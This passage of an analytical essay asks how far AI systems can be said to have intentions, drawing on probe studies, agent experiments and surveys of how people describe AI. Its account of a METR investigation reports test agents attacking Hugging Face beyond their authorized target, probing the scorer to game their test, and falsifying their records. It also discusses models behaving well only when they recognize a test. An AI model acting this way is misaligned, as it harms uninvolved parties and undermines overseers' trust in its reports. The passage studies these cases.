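Othello is again a good place to look for a sign that a move or a claim is wrong, rather than merely unexpected, because the rules define what counts as a mistake. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT and found that its activations separated legal from illegal moves. The probes could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

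They also looked for a sign of illegal moves without using labelled examples to train a probe. For each move t, they measured how far the activations had moved since the previous one:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

where zₜ is the list of activations at move t. They adjusted each distance for what is normal at that stage of a legal game, then compared the four distances starting at the suspect move with the four before it. After an illegal move, the activations tended to change less from move to move than they had before. This measure gave a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one 68% of the time. It did best on discs that trapped nothing, at 76%, and worst on discs placed on occupied squares, at 60%.

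The model's internal states therefore differ after a mistake, but this doesn't show that the model noticed the mistake. An illegal move also makes a game unlike the model's training data, which could affect the activations even if nothing in the model represented the move as wrong. Cao and colleagues found a correlation and left causation to later work. To test whether the model uses the signal, they could strengthen it after a legal move and see whether the model's next predictions changed as if the move had been illegal.

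The probes that Obeso and colleagues used on chatbots could also detect invented items in text that other models had written. The signal they found may therefore reflect how doubtful a passage is, whoever wrote it. Such a signal could still help a model catch its own mistakes, but finding it doesn't show that the model treats a mistake as its own or would do anything about it. Because a probe detected the errors, the result also doesn't show that the model meets Allen's second condition, which requires the system to detect some of its errors itself.

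### Who chooses the label

In all these experiments, a researcher chooses the labels for the state. Li and colleagues looked for "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT, and they nearly missed, with linear probes, a state that Nanda and colleagues found using the labels "mine" and "yours".

The hallucination label can also be applied too broadly. Obeso and colleagues counted an item as hallucinated if Claude found no support for it or too little information to decide, so a real but obscure person could get the same label as an invented one. A probe trained on these labels might partly detect how little the web contains about someone. Similarly, the models in PhantomBench treated rare real things somewhat like things that don't exist.

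Researchers can correct their label for an internal state by changing the state and observing the effect. In another experiment, Tuomi compared Phi-2's activations for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". The difference involved food, pets and temperature, so any of the three might have seemed the right label. He then changed the state for "The cold dog was" and measured the probability that the model would continue as if about food, relative to continuing as if about an animal. This probability was 3% when he made the state more like food, 1% when he made it less like a pet, and 98% when he did both. Also changing the part related to temperature made almost no further difference.

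Even after a successful edit to a model's internal state, that state could represent several different things. Turning a white disc black in Othello-GPT's internal state usually changes which moves are legal too, so the edited state could represent the disc or the legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that models trained on Othello tend to rely on the set of legal next moves when they learn new tasks. They might therefore treat two boards as alike because they allow the same moves, even if the discs are in different places. The models' states can't represent only the legal moves, because probes can recover nearly every disc. But the board may matter less to what the models learn next than we would expect from the probe results.

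No experiment of this kind can show that the states are about discs. Li and colleagues generated the training games with a program, so the games may never have involved a physical disc. This is the same problem as with English*. A gardening game with red and yellow tulips in place of the discs could produce the same lists of moves, and so the same weights and the same results for every probe and edit. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with a state and how this contributes to success or failure at its task. That would help to distinguish a state for "mine" from one for "black", but not a state about discs from one about tulips, because Othello-GPT's task of predicting the next move in a list is the same in either game.

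## Deployed agents, and surveys of how people describe AI

Researchers can rarely read or edit the activations of an agent deployed outside a laboratory. They usually have only a record of what it did and wrote, and someone has to decide how to describe it. Both "it looked for another way to reach its goal" and "it ran the next command" may fit the same line of a log. Surveys depend even more on description, because they record what people say about a system rather than what it does.

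### What long tasks add to short tests

A single answer can't show whether a system keeps a goal when something gets in its way. Suppose the woman who wants milk finds the shop shut and sets off for the petrol station instead. A wind-up toy would keep pushing against the locked door, but she changes her route and keeps her aim. If a friend then stops her to talk for ten minutes, she still carries on to the petrol station afterwards.

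*The Phantom Agent*, a law article by Gervais and Nay, reports an experiment of this kind. They asked an AI agent to build a small server program with a login, and introduced four kinds of failure as it worked, such as missing software or settings that became corrupted halfway through. In 50 trials the agent hardly ever repeated a command that had failed. It tried other methods, sometimes in a different programming language, and it never swapped the goal for an easier one. When it gave up, it stated what had stopped it. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start again with a new design.

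The agent didn't change its goal in any of the 50 trials, but it might still do so occasionally. If it changed its goal in 6% of tasks like this, a run of 50 without a change would still occur about 5% of the time. A bigger limitation is that the obstacles blocked the work without taking the agent away from it, so it may have kept to the goal only because the instructions were still in its context. A harder test would give it an unrelated job halfway through, long enough to push the original instructions out of its context, and see whether it went back to the server using its own notes.

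Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiment and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. So a language model did much of the work of deciding what counted as a change of goal.

Switching to a method that suits the obstacle is better evidence of intention than persistence alone, since a mail program that retries every hour also persists. As a control, an experimenter could break something the server doesn't need, such as the printer settings. An agent trying to get the server running should leave those settings alone, whereas one that has only learned to repair whatever is broken would fix them.

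In a second experiment, Gervais and Nay had two agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. They might have done this to get a better price, or they might have been imitating people who write about bargaining, who often mention budget limits. To distinguish these explanations, we could tell the buyer's agent that the seller has already seen its real budget. If the agent was using the false limit to get a better price, it should stop mentioning the limit.

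### Inferring a motive from a record

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test in which AI agents had to break into practice targets, each through one specified weakness. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, partly to find out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their answer.

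Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. To study motives, the investigators took 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and had AI analysts label the reasons in their transcripts. An agent could have several labels:

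| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its own task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels add up to 367, so the average agent had nearly four reasons. At least 86 agents had both of the two most common reasons, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. The analysts also picked a main reason for each agent. For about 60% it was learning about the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate, and that it did not have time to check the labels in detail.

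The agents' conduct is better evidence for the first motive than the labels are. Many agents were confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a solution. They could also produce the answers the test asked for, but treated those answers as useless on their own. The instructions had told them to use only the specified weakness, and in their chains of thought they assumed that the scorer would check this. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check. A desire to pass and a false belief that the scorer would check their method explain why agents that already had the answers kept looking for information about how the scorer worked.

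The investigators checked whether the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, they found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One chain of thought read, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

The agents might also have been following one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on a shared message board joined the attack, often without much deliberation. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. METR did not investigate this. Training can also produce a real desire to cooperate, as upbringing can, so the two explanations conflict only if the agents would have followed any message, however pointless. At least one agent called the attack malicious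 in its chain of thought and stayed out.

A third possibility is that many of the agents had no definite purpose. METR found that they often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting. An observer who assigns each agent a main motive may make its conduct seem more purposeful than it was.

The AI analysts made this more likely. There was far too much material for people to read in six days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worries that the resulting summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

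The most direct test of the main explanation would be to run the agents again, giving them convincing evidence that the scorer checks only the answer. If they then submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone, the supposed belief about the scorer would account for the change in behaviour. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The answers would help to distinguish a desire to pass from a trained habit of joining in.

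### When a model recognises a test

These agents behaved according to what they expected the program scoring them to check. Some tried to alter the records of their actions but not their chains of thought, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read those. Agents falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small-scale attempts at this.

A model's good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence about its goals if the model recognises the test. Suppose an agent's goal is either to stay within the limits that users set or only to pass tests. To use invented figures, both kinds of agent stay within the limits 95% of the time when they recognise a test. When they don't, the first kind still does so 95% of the time, but the second does so only 20% of the time.

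If neither agent could recognise the test, a pass would raise the probability of the first goal from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.2), or about 83%. But if the agent that only wants to pass recognises the test 80% of the time, it passes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80% of the time, and a pass raises the probability only to about 54%.

A model's ability to recognize tests is weaker evidence against the claim that it has goals at all. A driver who slows down only when she sees a police car has a belief about the police and a desire to avoid a fine. A model that behaves well only in tests could also be acting on a belief and a desire, or it could have learned to respond one way to text that looks like an exam and another way to everything else. To find out which, we could vary whether a task looks like a test separately from whether the model has evidence that it is one. For example, we could word a customer's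 real job like an exam question, and word a test like an ordinary job but mention in one sentence that examiners will read the result.

Watching agents at work removes some of the clues that let them recognize a test, but an agent might still mistake real work for a test. If it deleted a customer's files because it thought they were practice data, the deletion would be evidence of a false belief about the files, not of a desire to harm the customer.

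### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a way to turn observations of an agent into a score. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose** is keeping to a stable objective.
- **Foresight** is anticipating later consequences.
- **Volition** is starting actions that go beyond the prompt.
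- **Temporal commitment** is persisting over time and through disruption.
- **Coherence** is choosing steps, and giving explanations, that fit together as means to an end.

The overall score is the plain average, (P + F + V + T + C)/5. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, an average from 1 up to 2 at level 1, and one from 2 up to 3 at level 2. Level 3 runs from 3.0 up to 3.6, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Three invented agents show how the averaging works:

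| Purpose | Foresight | Volition | Temporal commitment | Coherence | Average | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16/5 = 3.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14/5 = 2.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18/5 = 3.6 | 4 |

The agent in the first row scores zero on foresight but still reaches level 3, the second-highest level. It ranks above the agent in the second row, which does fairly well on everything. The result would be the same if the zero were in any other column, so an agent whose steps didn't fit together as means to any end could also reach level 3.

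This is less strange if the aim is to decide how closely people should supervise an agent. An agent that starts projects and sticks to them without anticipating the consequences may need more supervision than one with balanced scores. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest restricting long tasks and unprompted actions for such an agent, and identifying one requires looking at the separate scores as well as the average.

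They call the test a proposal rather than a validated benchmark. Nobody has yet shown that different raters would give the same agent similar scores, and the boundaries between levels are provisional. Their one worked example, a system that drafts contracts and scores about 3.0, is hypothetical. They also recognise that a system could imitate intentional behaviour during an evaluation but stop once deployed.

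Even a validated version of Chiappetta and Mahari's test would not measure intentionality in the sense of aboutness. They define intentionality as a behavioural profile, and they want to measure it so that people remain accountable for what AI systems do. Their test doesn't assess whether an agent's search for a lease is about the lease. Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, would get the same score as a reasoner that behaved the same way. Developers could also lower an agent's score by having it retain less memory between sessions, although this wouldn't change what its states were about within a session.

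### Functional intent in law

Gervais and Nay make a similar proposal for the law. They argue that courts use intent to decide who is responsible for what, and have never treated it simply as a fact about someone's inner life. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable person would have concluded from his words and conduct that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

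Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while people and companies remained liable for it. They list five factors for courts to weigh: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps to a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is.

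The first two factors also matter to philosophers who want to know whether a system has desires. The other three depend at least partly on the people around the system. The same chatbot, with the same weights and replies, could count as acting intentionally when a company offers it to children but not when the company offers it to adults. Gervais and Nay accept such differences, and would also allow a system to meet the standard in tort law (the law of civil wrongs) but not in criminal law. They grant that Searle distinguished derived from original intentionality, but reply that the law has never required intent to be original. A court could follow their proposal without deciding whether the chatbot believes anything.

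### How people describe robots and chatbots

Researchers have mostly used robots to study how readily people ascribe mental states. Datteri (2026) reviews this work in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* and considers InStance, a questionnaire that Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019, perhaps the most advanced tool for it. InStance has 34 scenes, each told in three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scene, iCub leans towards a card player's hand while the player is looking away. Participants move a slider between two descriptions, "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". Each answer is scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully mental, and the participant's overall score is the average.

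An average score of 50 can come from someone who leaves the slider in the middle every time, or from someone who is certain that iCub has a mind in 17 scenes and certain that a mechanical description is right in the other 17. A high score doesn't show that participants think iCub really wants to cheat. They may find the mental description a convenient way to talk, or may be trying to please the experimenter.

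Researchers have also studied what prompts such descriptions. In a 2007 study, people were more likely to prefer an intentional description of a motorised wheelchair when it reacted to events than when it moved in a regular cycle. Experimenters have also told participants that either a person or an algorithm was controlling a robot's face. Participants' attention followed the robot's gaze more strongly when they thought a person was in control.

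In a 2012 brain-imaging study, participants played rock-paper-scissors against a person, a humanoid robot that supposedly had a strategy, and a random number generator. Two brain areas responded only to the person, while some others responded more to the robot than to the random number generator. Later studies partly revised these findings. In another study, researchers watched and interviewed six people who used a robotic shoe rack at a yoga class for six weeks.

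Datteri objects that these studies test only half of what Dennett called the intentional stance. They ask whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on them. Suppose two people both say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes its charging dock is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever makes sense given that belief and desire. The other expects it to follow a fixed rule of turning towards the room where it believes the dock is whenever it wants to recharge. They would give the same answers on a questionnaire. But if someone left a chair in the kitchen doorway, the first might expect the robot to look for a way round, and the second might expect it to drive into the chair.

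The mechanical descriptions in InStance may also attribute mental states to the robot. In another scene, participants choose between "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri points out that tracking a hand arguably requires an internal state that represents where the hand is.

A 1995 experiment with infants shows how to test whether observers expect something to act rationally. Gergely and colleagues showed one group of 12-month-olds a ball that took a curved path around an obstacle to reach its goal. Another group saw the same path, but with the obstacle behind the ball, where it blocked nothing. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it took a new, straight one, as if they expected it to go the shortest way.

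We could adapt this to AI agents. People could watch an agent work around a broken search tool, learn that someone had repaired the tool, and say what they expected the agent to do next. Anyone who thought the agent was acting rationally should expect it to go back to the search tool.

People are even more inclined to describe chatbots in mental terms, because almost everything that used to talk to us was a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that grammar also contributes. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb gives ChatGPT the role of a speaker. They add that experts use such language too, and can thereby assume the understanding that is in dispute.

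### Why ascription is weak evidence

In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a short film of triangles and a circle moving about, and described chases, fights, fear and escape. The shapes had no beliefs or desires, so people's readiness to describe a chatbot in such terms is weak evidence that it has any. One explanation, which Freire and colleagues attribute to Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett, is that failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for one does little harm. If that is right, we should expect people to see agents where there are none.

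People's responses can also change while the robot stays the same, so at least some of the variation in such studies comes from the observers. Participants responded differently to a robot's face when told that a person controlled it. Freire and colleagues describe research in which participants' belief that objects have spirits affected how they described robots, and the effect differed between East Asia and the West.

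Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, the 1960s program that played a therapist, but lasts with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that an impression can last without being correct. A better imitation would also make the impression last longer.

An interpretationist can agree with all this and still give the ascriptions some weight if they help people predict what a system will do. Someone who sees a triangle as a bully makes no prediction that could fail after the film ends. A programmer who works with a coding agent every day constantly makes predictions that could fail. If she thinks the agent believes a file is out of date, she expects it to check the file before using it, and she soon finds out if she is wrong. If she still describes the agent this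 way after months of working with it, that is better evidence than a slider rating someone gives after seeing three photographs.

Researchers could test whether mental descriptions of an agent help people predict its behavior. They could show two groups the same record of an agent's work, and ask one group to describe the agent in terms of beliefs and goals and the other in terms of procedures. Both groups would then predict what the agent will do when it meets an obstacle that isn't in the record. If the first group got 70% right and the second 50%, the mental description would have captured something that the procedural one missed. If both got 50%, people's preference for the mental description would be evidence about how people think, but very little evidence about the agent.
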